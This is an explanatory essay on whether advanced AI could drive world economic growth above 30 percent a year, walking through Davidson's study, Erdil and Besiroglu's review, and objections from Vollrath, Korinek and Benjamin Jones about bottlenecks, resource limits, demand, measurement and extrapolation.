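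In this simulation, whether people keep a few tasks forever makes no visible difference for 75 years. The speed at which machines take over the other tasks matters far more, and critics dispute that speed. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, sees these bottlenecks as the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than people in the industry do.

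Forecasts for the coming decade also differ among economists who expect only partial automation. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 points. Both estimates are for AI much less capable than Davidson considers, so neither is strong evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

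### Tasks that do not exist yet

The task model handles new kinds of work, such as computer repair, badly. Trammell and Korinek pointed out to Davidson that a new task can only reduce output in the model. Every task is essential, so a new one has to take workers or machines from the others. With σ at 0.5 and people doing everything, 10 percent more tasks would lower output by about 17 percent. In reality, people take up new products and methods because they are useful.

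Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by keeping the list of tasks fixed and allowing new ways to do each one. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for instance, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

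Leaving out new goods and tasks could make the model either too pessimistic or too optimistic about explosive growth. New goods may give people something to buy when they have enough of the old ones, so spending may shift less to the remaining human tasks. But if people keep inventing work that only humans can do, the fraction of tasks left to them may stop falling. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have used this idea to explain why growth and capital's share of income were stable in the past. Davidson answers that machines with all human abilities would learn new tasks as quickly as people. Less capable AI might not, in which case the new tasks could hold back growth.

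## Whether an economy could grow 30 percent a year

Even if machines could do every essential task, an economy might still not grow 30 percent a year. No large economy has come close to that rate, and many of the equations that predict such growth eventually predict infinite output. Real economies also need materials, experiments and permits, which growth models leave out. If explosive growth were near, economic data should already contain some sign of it. Davidson was unconvinced by the objections about precedent and infinite output, but found the other two partly convincing.

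### Growth without precedent

China is the usual example of very fast growth. According to figures Davidson cites, its output grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, or about 35-fold in total. At 30 percent a year, the same expansion would take less than 14 years. China could also copy existing technology from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Davidson replied that the same reasoning would have failed in the past. In 5000 BCE, when growth had never passed 0.03 percent a year, it would have ruled out 0.3 percent, and in 1750 it would have ruled out 3 percent. He conceded that 30 percent growth by 2100 would require the fastest tenfold rise in the growth rate on record, since the last one took more than 150 years even if counted from 1750. But the one before it took thousands of years, so he thought past durations were a poor guide to the next one.

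This reply shows that an unprecedented growth rate can still happen. The probability of one depends on whether one counts by centuries or by doublings of the economy. The growth rate has risen tenfold twice in about 7,000 years, which implies a roughly 2 percent chance of another such rise by 2100 if every century is equally likely to bring one. But the growth rate has tended to rise as the economy gets larger, by about 46 percent per doubling in Roodman's estimate, so a tenfold rise would take about six doublings. GWP once took more than 2,000 years to double and now takes 23. At today's pace it would double about three times before 2100, and more if growth speeds up. Davidson criticized the economist Bryan Caplan for what seemed to be an extremely low starting probability, because the actual history of GWP would have astonished anyone who began with one.

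Erdil and Besiroglu considered a narrower version of the objection. Electricity, cars, airplanes and computers changed how people live, yet growth per person in the richest countries stayed near 2 percent a year. They agreed that this record gives any new technology a low starting probability of causing explosive growth. Fusion reactors, for example, would be valuable but probably wouldn't cause it. They thought AI was different because labor is the only very important input that people can't increase by investing more. This answer depends on their growth models, and someone who distrusts those models can still reasonably treat AI as one more important invention.

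### Models that reach infinity

In many of the models where growth accelerates, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Davidson quotes Robert Solow's 1994 remark that a quantity may well pass any limit eventually, but that passing it "before Christmas" is very different. A critic can argue that if a model predicts something impossible, its less extreme predictions shouldn't be trusted either.

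Davidson answered that scientists routinely use theories that hold only within limits. Newton's mechanics is accurate for objects moving much more slowly than light, and economists' assumption that people act rationally works well in some situations and badly in others. The feedback loop between output, capital and technology must stop once people use the available resources in the best possible way, so output will never be infinite, but this does not show that the loop is close to stopping. He also pointed to models in which growth speeds up greatly without output ever becoming infinite, such as Nordhaus's and a 1993 model by Ronald Lee.

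The reply is sound, but it leaves open how large the economy can get before the equations stop working. In Roodman's power law, output becomes infinite about six years after growth reaches 30 percent, so anyone who trusts the equation up to that point has to expect it to fail within a few years afterward. By the time growth reached 30 percent, the economy would be about 66 times as large as it was at 3 percent growth, and it would need enough land, energy and materials for that size. If growth jumped as soon as machines replaced workers, however, it could reach 30 percent in a smaller economy.

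### Land, energy and materials

Erdil and Besiroglu compared how much land and energy people use now with how much is available on Earth. The last column of the table assumes that people use land and energy no more efficiently than today, so the use of both has to grow as fast as output.

| Input | Used now | Available | Possible expansion | Years of 30 percent growth before it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
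| Energy | 4 × 10^13 watts | 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight | About 1,100-fold | 27 |
| Land | 1.5 million km² built up | 100 million km² habitable | About 67-fold | 16 |

On these figures, the economy would run out of land at almost exactly the size at which Roodman's equation reaches 30 percent growth. That is a coincidence, and people can put up taller buildings or build in deserts. But they also need habitable land for farming, and nobody could capture all the sunlight.

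Erdil and Besiroglu rounded their estimate of how much the economy could expand to a hundredfold, and concluded that explosive growth could happen if full automation took 20 years or less. But a hundredfold expansion over 20 years is average growth of 26 percent a year. To reach 30 percent, the expansion would have to take about 17 years or less. If it took 40 years, growth would fall well short of explosive.

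They also estimated from history how often new limits appear. Growth has become about 30 times as fast since the agricultural era, which is 1.5 factors of ten, and over that time it met one new limit, the end of population's response to output. A rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives

1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40 percent

as the probability that another limit appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. Since this figure comes from a single event, it is very rough. They lowered their own estimate to between 10 and 33 percent, partly because output now seems to respond more strongly to capital and labor than their model requires.

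They were much less worried about absolute physical limits, such as the energy that any computation must use. They estimated that computers on Earth could in principle perform 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 virtual workers if matching one human brain takes about 10^23 operations a year. That is more than ten million times the current population. Such limits rule out endless growth but are too distant to matter much for a forecast to 2100.

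The speed of construction is a more serious problem than the final amount of resources. China once grew by about 15 percent in one year, and Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the world would need to grow only twice as fast, with AI helping to build. They found that delays in investment do not prevent explosive growth if people can expand the stock of machines and buildings by 30 percent a year. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because when machines do all the work, output grows about as fast as that stock does. It remains unclear whether mines, ports, factories and power grids could all expand that quickly together.

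### Experiments, habits and laws

Davidson listed other obstacles that the models ignore. Researchers have to run physical experiments, governments may restrict AI, people need time to adjust to new technologies and institutions, and complex systems may have a maximum speed of growth. He gave several reasons to think 30 percent might be possible anyway:

- Removing obstacles would be so profitable that people would try very hard to do it, and a single country that succeeded would be enough.
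- Large economies have already grown by 10 percent a year, a third of the required rate.
- People manage companies that grow by 30 percent a year. Individuals whose wealth grows that fast get used to it and want more.
- AI workers could run much faster than human ones.
- Bacteria can double in number every ten minutes under ideal conditions, and there is evidence that phytoplankton, the tiny plants that drift in the sea, can double in a day.

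Companies that grow by 30 percent a year suggest that managers could cope with such growth, but these companies can hire workers from other companies, buy machines that others make and take customers from competitors, none of which a whole economy can do. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would double in 2.6 years. Bacteria can double much faster, which shows that physics doesn't prevent a system that copies itself from growing that quickly. But bacteria copy one existing design using the nutrients around them, and they stop growing when the nutrients run out.

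Faster AI workers would save time on thinking, but some research is mostly waiting, such as a drug trial that follows patients for five years. Researchers could run more trials at once or replace some with simulations, and growth could concentrate in industries that need few slow experiments. In his review of the study, Anton Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy that trades with it does not.

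The argument about a single country is stronger, but world growth would not reach 30 percent as soon as that country's did. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 40 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. World growth is then about 12 percent at first and passes 30 percent after about seven years. By then the country's economy is about ten times as large, and it must have found the materials for that expansion at home or bought them from slower-growing countries.

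Davidson thought it less than 50 percent likely that some obstacle of this kind would prevent 30 percent growth. His forecast depends heavily on this estimate, but he called the arguments on both sides speculative and said he had spent very little time on the question, which he thought deserved its own research project.

Erdil and Besiroglu described three ways regulation could slow AI. Governments could restrict the training of the largest systems, ban AI from certain work unless people supervise it, or interpret copyright law so that developers cannot use much of the available data. Erdil and Besiroglu considered such regulation more plausible than it would have been ten years earlier, because training advanced AI takes so much computing power that governments can find and control it.

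They still thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. AI that can do most work would be worth far more than any recent invention and could give a country a large military advantage, so governments would be tempted to allow it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for training. In image recognition, estimates of the time this takes to halve range from 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take a tenth of that within two and a half to four and a half years, and a rule aimed only at very large training runs would no longer cover it.

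They cited England as a precedent. From the 1780s it tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints, and by the 1840s the government had given up and repealed the bans. But these laws were meant to keep technology from foreigners, whereas growth also depends on whether countries restrict AI at home. A country can require a doctor to approve every treatment without any worldwide surveillance. If many countries kept such rules, the law would still require people to do some essential tasks.

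Regulation can also prevent explosive growth by slowing AI without stopping it. If AI eventually raises output 10,000-fold, the gain has to be spread over more than 35 years to keep average growth below 30 percent a year. About 18 years is enough for a hundredfold gain, and eight years for an eightfold gain. Delays of this length are common in the adoption of new technology, so regulation matters most if the total gain from AI is modest.

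### How Erdil and Besiroglu rated the objections

In their 2023 review, revised in 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu rated nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all work.

| Rating | Probability that the objection prevents explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 10–33% | Regulation; inputs that people cannot increase, such as land; slow automation; difficulty in making AI reliable; official statistics that miss the growth |
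| Very unlikely | 1–10% | Research that gets harder than expected; preferences for human workers; the record of earlier technologies; physical limits |

They considered slow automation one of the more compelling objections. Some tasks, especially physical ones, might need far more computing power and data than others, so automating the whole economy would take many decades. They replied that it would take no more than 30 to 40 years to close even the largest gap anyone had plausibly suggested, a factor of 10^10 in the computing power for training. However, if output rose 10,000-fold steadily over 40 years, it would grow 26 percent a year, just short of 30 percent.

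They also argued that growth would be uneven, because automating the last tasks removes the last obstacles to output. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines are plentiful, and people automate 1 percent of today's tasks every year. Growth from automation is then 2 percent in the first year and 4 percent after 50 years, and it passes 30 percent only after 93 years, when people do about 7 percent of the tasks. This supports the claim that growth would explode at some point. But if the process had started in 2020, growth would not pass 30 percent until around 2113, so uneven growth does not guarantee an explosion this century.

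They considered what happens if developers cannot get AI systems to do what people intend, so that companies keep people in charge of important decisions. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity between tasks were one-third, they thought it quite plausible that this would prevent explosive growth. They were more optimistic when they used the same two values to discuss people's preference for human workers. They calculated that output would still rise about eightfold, which could produce explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade. Both conclusions can be right, because an eightfold rise means average growth above 30 percent only if it takes less than eight years. Their ratings therefore depend on how fast they expect output to rise, which the calculation does not show.

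Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that if AI capable of nearly all work arrives, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They considered anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. Simply combining their ratings of the objections would give a lower figure. If each objection in the upper row of the table has a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, each in the lower row has a 5 percent chance, and these chances are independent, the probability that none of them prevents it is 27 percent.

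They avoided this result by arguing that the objections are related. If large numbers of very capable AI systems are good at solving problems, they will find ways around most obstacles at once. This is reasonable, but it also means several obstacles could remain together if extra intelligence matters less than expected. Open Philanthropy supported the review and Davidson gave feedback on it, so it is not an independent check on the 2021 study.

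### What the data could show

Before the industrial revolution noticeably affected total output, manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy. If explosive growth were close, some industry that could dominate the economy should be growing by 30 percent a year or more. Davidson thought the absence of such signs in the main economic statistics was a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but he did not know how early the signs should appear.

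He suggested that machine learning might be an early sign. One report had forecast that the market for deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would grow by an average of 42 percent a year from 2017 to 2023. Many small industries grow that fast for a while and never affect the whole economy. Machine learning could be different because it may eventually automate a large share of intellectual work.

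The next table shows how much warning total output would give. It assumes that an industry starts at 0.1 percent of the world economy and grows by 42 percent a year, everything else grows by 3 percent, and relative prices stay the same.

| Years from the start | Industry's share of the economy | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 11% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 38% | 18% |
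| 24 | 69% | 30% |

For ten years, the effect on total growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom. After that, growth would rise from 4 to 30 percent in 14 years. Normal growth figures are therefore weak evidence against explosive growth two decades later. But the industry would also have to grow about 4,500-fold without slowing down, which is far harder than growing rapidly for a few years.

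Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in other statistics. If information technology were leading to explosive growth by replacing labor with capital, then productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital should change. He tested seven such predictions on American data. By Davidson's account, five tests suggested the economy was not moving toward explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that a simple projection put explosive growth around 2100.

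An earlier version of the paper contains six tests of production, which show what Nordhaus was measuring.

| Expected if growth is about to accelerate | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Against |
| Capital's share of income rises | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly for |
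| Capital grows faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output since 1960 | Against |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | A rise overall, but a recent fall for computers | Weakly for |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration | Against |

The last test checked whether official statistics missed improvements in computers and software. If they did, the industries that use these technologies would seem to become more productive for no visible reason.

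Nordhaus estimated a date from capital's share using a simulation in which total growth passes 20 percent, his threshold, when the share passes 80 percent. At its recent pace, the share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. He warned that nobody understood well why the share had risen, and that part of the rise might reflect housing or measurement errors. But a straight-line projection is a poor test of whether a trend will accelerate, because it assumes a constant pace.

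Davidson took these results as a reason to lower his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but they hardly changed his view of the period from 2050 to 2100. He cited work by Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind its best capabilities. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity*, a forum post about the paper, also counted the results as evidence against an early acceleration, but added that an acceleration even a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

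The data in these tests end around 2014, before today's AI systems existed, so they provide little evidence about the effects of current AI.

Official figures might also miss rapid growth, for example because people pay nothing for many online services. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this unlikely to hide explosive growth, citing an estimate that counting free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent.

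Spending on AI can cause the opposite error, because it raises output before AI makes anyone more productive, and even if AI never does. Suppose companies in an economy of $30 trillion raise their yearly spending on data centers by $300 billion. Output rises by 1 percent that year if all the extra spending goes to domestic suppliers with spare capacity, but by only a third of a percent if two-thirds of it goes to imports. If spending then stays at the new level, it adds nothing to growth the next year.

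The revenue of AI companies is also an imperfect measure. When a law firm pays for an AI system, the payment is income for the seller and a cost for the firm, so total output rises only if the firm produces more or does the same work with fewer resources. Rapid revenue growth shows that customers expect a benefit, but not how large it is.

A better measure is how much output the equipment adds each year. Capital in a rich country earns about 40 percent of income and is worth about three years of output, so it yields roughly 13 percent a year. At that yield, $300 billion of data centers adds about $40 billion a year, or slightly more than 0.1 percent of output in this example. If machines did all the work, sustained growth of 30 percent at current rates of saving would require a yield of about 140 percent across the whole capital stock, more than ten times today's. Because companies build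 for the most profitable uses first, the yield would have to stay high as the number of data centers multiplied.

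## Reviewers' objections about prices, spending and what output measures

GWP adds up goods and services, weighting each by its price. Two economists who reviewed drafts of the study argued that this could keep GWP growth far below 30 percent a year even if AI made much of the economy enormously productive. One asked what people would buy as they got richer, and the other whose purchases count as output.

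The argument about spending comes from a review quoted in *on not feeling the agi*, a LessWrong essay that attributes it to Dietrich Vollrath. He is a growth economist whom Davidson thanks in the study's acknowledgments. Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth in GWP at about zero, even if AI could replace people in all tasks. He put the probability of explosive growth in productivity at about 20 percent. The figures differ because he expected people to respond to a huge rise in productivity in ways that would cancel much of the growth in output.

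He thought AI research was the best argument for an acceleration. If the stock of AI grows by 20 percent a year and the number of researchers can grow by only 2 percent, using AI for research should raise productivity growth about tenfold. But Bloom and co-authors estimate that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology, so this would sustain productivity growth of only about 6 percent a year.

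### How a cheap product loses its weight

Productivity growth in the whole economy is roughly the average of the growth rates of all products, each weighted by its share of spending. Vollrath's example has two products. Productivity grows by 50 percent a year in making product A and by 10 percent in making product B. Suppose that people start by spending equal amounts on both, and that prices fall as fast as productivity rises:

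1. In the first year, total productivity grows by about 30 percent, the average of 50 and 10.
2. The price of A falls by a third and the price of B by 9 percent. A is now 27 percent cheaper relative to B.
3. To keep A's share of spending constant, people would have to buy 36 percent more of A relative to B. If the elasticity of substitution between the products is 0.5, they buy only 17 percent more, and A's share falls from 50 to 46 percent.
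4. Total productivity then grows by about 28 percent in the second year, although productivity in each product is rising as fast as before.

The table continues the calculation and compares it with an elasticity of 2, at which people buy so much more of the cheaper product that they spend more on it.

| Years from the start | A's share, elasticity 0.5 | Total growth, elasticity 0.5 | A's share, elasticity 2 | Total growth, elasticity 2 |
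|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 23% | 83% | 43% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 96% | 48% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% | 99.8% | 50% |

Growth falls toward the slower product's rate if the elasticity is below 1, rises toward the faster product's rate if it is above 1, and stays at 30 percent if it is exactly 1. When the elasticity is below 1, the decline comes sooner if A improves faster. If productivity in making A doubled every year and productivity in making B stayed the same, A's share would fall from 50 to 25 percent in about three years instead of seven, and growth would fall toward zero.

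Vollrath thought the evidence clearly favored an elasticity below 1 for broad groups of products. Manufacturing's share of output has fallen, as farming's did before it. When refrigerators are cheap, people take a vacation or pay for surgery or a class instead of buying ten more refrigerators. *on not feeling the agi* adds that every earlier wave of automation had this effect. Anyone who ignored it would have wrongly predicted explosive growth from farm machinery or Moore's Law, so those who ignore it for AI have to explain why AI would be different.

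He also described two ways the argument could fail. If AI raised productivity by at least 20 percent a year for every product, growth would tend toward the slowest product's rate, which would still be very fast. New kinds of products could also attract spending and keep growth high for a while. But he doubted that AI could improve everything. He could not see how it would make a massage or an exercise class more productive, and he did not want a restaurant dinner with his wife to be more efficient. He expected people to start paying for traditional, handmade goods because they take so much work.

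The example leaves out growth in the amount of inputs. If machines can make both A and B, people can produce more B by building more machines, even if productivity in making B never improves. Output can then grow quickly without productivity growth, as it does in Nordhaus's model after technology stops improving. Vollrath's argument is therefore strongest for products that need human workers or scarce materials, which are like the essential tasks in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

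### One economy, several growth rates

When relative prices change this much, the growth rate depends on which prices statisticians use. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and constant total inputs, people have 20 times as much of A and 4.3 times as much of B after ten years. The table shows how much total output has grown.

| Prices used to add up A and B | Rise in output over ten years | Average growth per year |
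|---|---|---|
| Prices at the start | 12-fold | 28% |
| Prices updated continuously | 7-fold | 22% |
| Prices after ten years | 5-fold | 17% |

All three figures describe the same goods. Using prices from the start gives A a large weight because it was still expensive then, while using prices from the end gives it almost none. The usual compromise is to update the prices as they change, which matches the declining weights in Vollrath's argument. But an economy could still pass a threshold of 30 percent a year under one method and miss it under another, so the threshold is less exact than it looks.

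### How much people would want

Davidson discussed the objection with Vollrath by email and agreed that it made 30 percent growth less likely. He did not think it ruled such growth out, because most people are still far from having all they want. Average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so bringing everyone up to the American level would raise GWP about sixfold. Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the American average, and bringing everyone up to those levels would raise it 60- to 6,000-fold.

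At 30 percent a year, a sixfold rise takes about seven years, a 60-fold rise 16 years and a 6,000-fold rise 33 years. Davidson counted only periods of more than ten years when he set his probability of explosive growth, so catching up with the United States would not be enough by itself. Vollrath accepted the point about poorer countries, but added that 30 percent growth would soon make everyone rich enough for the limits of demand to matter, although that might still be a hundred years away.

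Vollrath rejected the comparison with rich people. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is roughly 60,000 times as wealthy as Vollrath but does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Bezos invests most of his income, and Vollrath expected that he spends much of the rest on things that take a lot of work, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn.

Vollrath then gave an example with 99 ordinary people and one rich one. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. The rich person consumes 10,000 units, each of which takes two units of inputs. Together they get 10,099 units of goods from 20,099 units of inputs, slightly more than half a unit of goods per unit of inputs. If all 100 lived like the rich person, they would get 1 million units of goods from 2 million units of inputs, or exactly half a unit per unit of inputs, so productivity would fall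 slightly.

The example supports Vollrath's claim about productivity, but GWP would still rise enormously. If prices reflect the inputs needed, each of the rich person's goods counts twice as much as an ordinary one, and GWP rises about 100-fold. That takes about 100 times as many inputs. People could not supply them by working more, but a growing stock of machines might, unless buyers insist on goods made by people.

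By the end of the exchange, Vollrath was sure that productivity would reach a maximum, but he did not know whether that would be 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level. He was open to the two highest figures and thought reaching the maximum could take decades or centuries. If output could rise by the same factors, growth of 30 percent a year could last at most about three years with a twofold limit, 18 years with a 100-fold limit and 26 years with a 1,000-fold limit.

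An economy limited to 100 or 1,000 times its current size could still grow explosively by Davidson's definition. Vollrath's near-zero probability therefore also requires the economy to approach its limit slowly, and his argument about demand supports that less well than it supports the limit itself. Spending could shift early to slow-growing products, but how early depends on how much people in poorer countries still want to buy.

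Davidson also asked about robots that could mine materials and build more robots without human help. People might stop making them once they had enough servants, but they might also build huge numbers to research health or gain a military advantage. Vollrath agreed that this could keep growth going. He wrote that he would always want better health but not always more butlers, and that health might even become more valuable as life became more comfortable. But if medical progress remained slow, strong demand for health would shift spending there, and total productivity growth would fall toward the rate in health.

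### Shorter working weeks and less investment

Vollrath also objected that the models Davidson used explain productivity, while his report is about output. People have worked fewer hours as they have become richer. If productivity rose by 30 percent a year and a third of the gain reached wages, wages would grow by 10 percent a year, and someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much at 35. That person might then retire or work 15 hours a week. If people reduced the labor and capital they provide as fast as productivity rose, GWP would not grow at all.

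Shorter hours can offset only a limited amount of growth. Cutting a 40-hour week to 15 hours reduces labor by a factor of 2.7, which offsets less than four years of 30 percent growth even if output falls in proportion to hours. To offset 30 percent growth every year, hours would have to fall by 23 percent a year, leaving a working week of 11 hours after five years and 3 hours after ten. Output could keep growing after that only if machines produced almost all of it.

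Davidson replied that if AI automated most production, people could work less without reducing output. Vollrath accepted this in principle but did not think it plausible within 50 to 100 years. He expected people to stop providing labor much sooner than capital. Even if machines eventually did all the work, he thought people might choose to own fewer of them, because one family can use only so many robot servants.

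This is a serious problem for models with a fixed saving rate. In the example of an economy that grows by 30 percent a year because machines do all the work, people invest 25 percent of output. People who had as much as they wanted could instead invest 3.6 percent, which would only replace worn-out machines, and growth would stop. Davidson summarized the point as a preference for less capital and slower growth, and Vollrath agreed with the summary. This preference might not hold everywhere, because countries that compete for power would still have a reason to invest.

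### Growth measured from the human point of view

In his objections, Vollrath accepts GWP as the measure of output. Korinek began *Comments on GWP Growth* by asking "growth in what?" GWP and gross domestic product (GDP), the same measure for one country, count final goods, which are goods and services that people consume, such as food, and lasting equipment that companies invest in, such as a server farm. They don't separately count intermediate goods, such as the flour that a bakery uses up, because the price of the bread already includes them.

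Korinek asked the reader to imagine being an AI system running in the cloud. The server farm counts as final output when a company builds it, but the energy and maintenance the system uses every day are mostly intermediate goods and add nothing to GDP by themselves. If AI systems also made energy more expensive for people, real human GDP could even fall. In one of Korinek's central scenarios, AI takes off while the human economy stagnates in relative terms.

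Korinek illustrated this with two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by people and the other by AIs. The humans sell simple goods such as oil, and their technology hardly changes. The AIs sell services, and their technology doubles every year. The services amaze the humans but are only a small part of what they buy, and the humans pay more for energy every year. Human GDP rises modestly, while output as the AIs measure it almost doubles every year. Korinek thought this could continue indefinitely.

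The example depends on AI services being a small share of human spending. If people spend 3 percent of their income on these services and the amount they get doubles in a year, this adds about 3 percentage points to growth. If the price then halves every year and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the contribution falls to about 2 points in the second year and 1.5 in the third. This decline is Vollrath's effect. If people could easily replace other goods with AI services, the services' share of spending would rise, and human GDP would take off too.

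### AI systems that produce for one another

The models of full automation raise a harder question, because in them machines mostly produce more machines. Suppose that world output is 100, including 1 of new data centers, and that all other output grows by 3 percent a year. AI companies also buy services worth 10 from one another and use them up at once. The AI economy could grow in two ways.

| What doubles every year for ten years | Its size after ten years | World output after ten years |
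|---|---|---|
| Services that AI companies sell to one another | 10,240 | About 134 |
| Construction of data centers | 1,024 | About 1,157 |

The services that AI companies sell to one another do not add to world output, because what one company earns from them is another company's cost. Counting the companies' profits would not change this. In national accounts, total income equals the value of final output, so these sales cannot raise total profits and wages unless final output rises too. The data centers count as final output because they are investment. In this example, world growth passes 30 percent in the seventh year, when data centers are about half of all output.

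Explosive growth from building more and more machines would therefore appear in GWP even if people consumed hardly any of the output. Korinek's objection is stronger for an AI economy that grows through services, energy use and better software on a fixed number of computers. Software can count as investment, since Davidson includes intellectual property in capital, but output measures weight it by its price. If AI systems copied one another's programs for free, the programs could be extremely useful and still add almost nothing to GWP.

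Statisticians could include the services by treating AI systems as consumers. On the two islands, if AI output doubled every year and human output grew by 3 percent, combined growth would exceed 30 percent once the AI island produced about 28 percent of the total. The same events would then be explosive growth if AI systems counted as consumers and ordinary growth if they did not. Choosing between these definitions means deciding whose consumption matters, and the growth models provide no basis for that decision.

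Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on GWP, so the AI on Korinek's second island would not count as transformative, however powerful it became. Korinek thought the study left out the possibility that transformative AI could arrive without large increases in GWP, perhaps even with falling living standards. Given that possibility, a low probability of explosive growth would be less reassuring than it seems.

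Davidson added notes to the review where he had changed the study, but he did not respond to this point in any of them. In the published version, he mentions the virtual AI economy only in a footnote to his reasons for thinking 30 percent growth possible. The footnote reads as support for fast growth, although Korinek had raised the idea to explain why GWP might not show such growth.

### Extrapolation and the changes Davidson made

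Both reviewers used biology to explain why they distrusted extrapolating from past growth. Vollrath's daughter tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed barely over 100. Korinek described how life stayed single-celled for billions of years, after which organisms grew larger at an accelerating rate, up to the dinosaurs. Extending that trend would give organisms big enough to reach the moon. These comparisons are good reasons to expect any acceleration to end. They are less useful for predicting when, because doctors can compare a child with many others, but there is no other world economy to compare with ours.

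Vollrath thought the study seemed to treat explosive growth as the expected outcome and leave critics to disprove it. He recommended starting from steady growth of about 2 percent and describing the conditions under which growth could explode. Davidson replied that he had meant to contrast two possible defaults, one based on steady growth since the nineteenth century and the other on rising growth over 10,000 years. He edited the abstract to make this clearer.

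Korinek suggested putting some weight on steady growth, some on accelerating growth, and significant weight on neither pattern continuing. Several unrelated processes might by chance have produced what looks like a single trend. Davidson agreed and wrote that the study now made clear all the growth models may leave out something important.

Davidson also changed the central argument after this review. The draft had heavily emphasized whether labor grows in response to output. Korinek proposed asking which inputs people can accumulate, now and in the future, and whether returns to all of them together are decreasing, constant or increasing. Davidson adopted this, so the published study refers to increasing returns to accumulable inputs instead of only to capital and labor. He also clarified the difference between models that explain the source of growth and models that take it as given.

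Korinek agreed with Davidson that models fitted to past growth cannot predict when advanced AI will arrive, because its arrival would change how the economy grows. A forecast would need evidence of a slow process that has made labor steadily easier to replace over the past two centuries and will eventually lead to a takeoff, and he saw no clear sign of one in the data. But he thought researchers might be able to predict transformative AI by watching whether the economy was getting closer to increasing returns to the inputs people can accumulate.

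## Reviewers' objections to the growth models and the evidence for them

Vollrath and Korinek asked whether a boom driven by AI would show up in GWP. Benjamin Jones doubted that the boom would happen, and his review makes the most detailed case against Davidson's conclusion. He wrote the 2017 paper on essential tasks with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. Davidson lists him as one of four reviewers of the final version, while Korinek, Growiec, Trammell and Garfinkel read drafts. Benjamin Jones found the report balanced and clear, but thought it made 30 percent growth seem substantially more likely than it is. He declined to give a probability and called such growth "very unlikely".

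### A tenfold rise or three percentage points

Davidson argued that because growth has risen from 0.03 to 0.3 to 3 percent a year, nobody should rule out another tenfold rise. Jones agreed that growth has accelerated enormously, citing an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett (1997) that needs no ancient data. People below some minimum income starve, and American income per person is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2 percent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years. If income had grown that fast before the late eighteenth century, earlier people would have been too poor to survive, so growth in income per person must have been close to zero for most of history.

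Jones objected to measuring the acceleration as a ratio, because the ratio depends heavily on the ancient growth rate. The rise to 3 percent was tenfold if early growth was 0.3 percent, a hundredfold if it was 0.03 percent, and infinite if it was zero. If a tenfold rise is a precedent for growth of 30 percent, a hundredfold or larger rise would be a precedent for 300 percent or more. The increase was about 3 percentage points in each case, and nothing in history resembles an increase of 30 points.

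Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient growth rate and said he was now less inclined to rely on it, but he still found the argument somewhat persuasive. He argued that an economist in 1600 who trusted the ratio would have been right that 3 percent growth was possible, while one who counted percentage points would have been wrong. He also suggested using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the economy, which would exclude arbitrarily low starting values.

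These replies show that an unprecedented rise is possible, but they do little to make it likely. If the economist who trusted the ratio in 1600 had made the same argument in 1900, he would have been wrong for the next 120 years. The rule about doublings excludes zero growth, because the economy would never double, but it allows 0.03 percent growth if that rate lasts long enough. Davidson's growth multiplier model also relies on ratios. If growth could rise only 3 percentage points at a time, reaching 30 percent would take nine more increases, each as large as the whole increase since prehistory.

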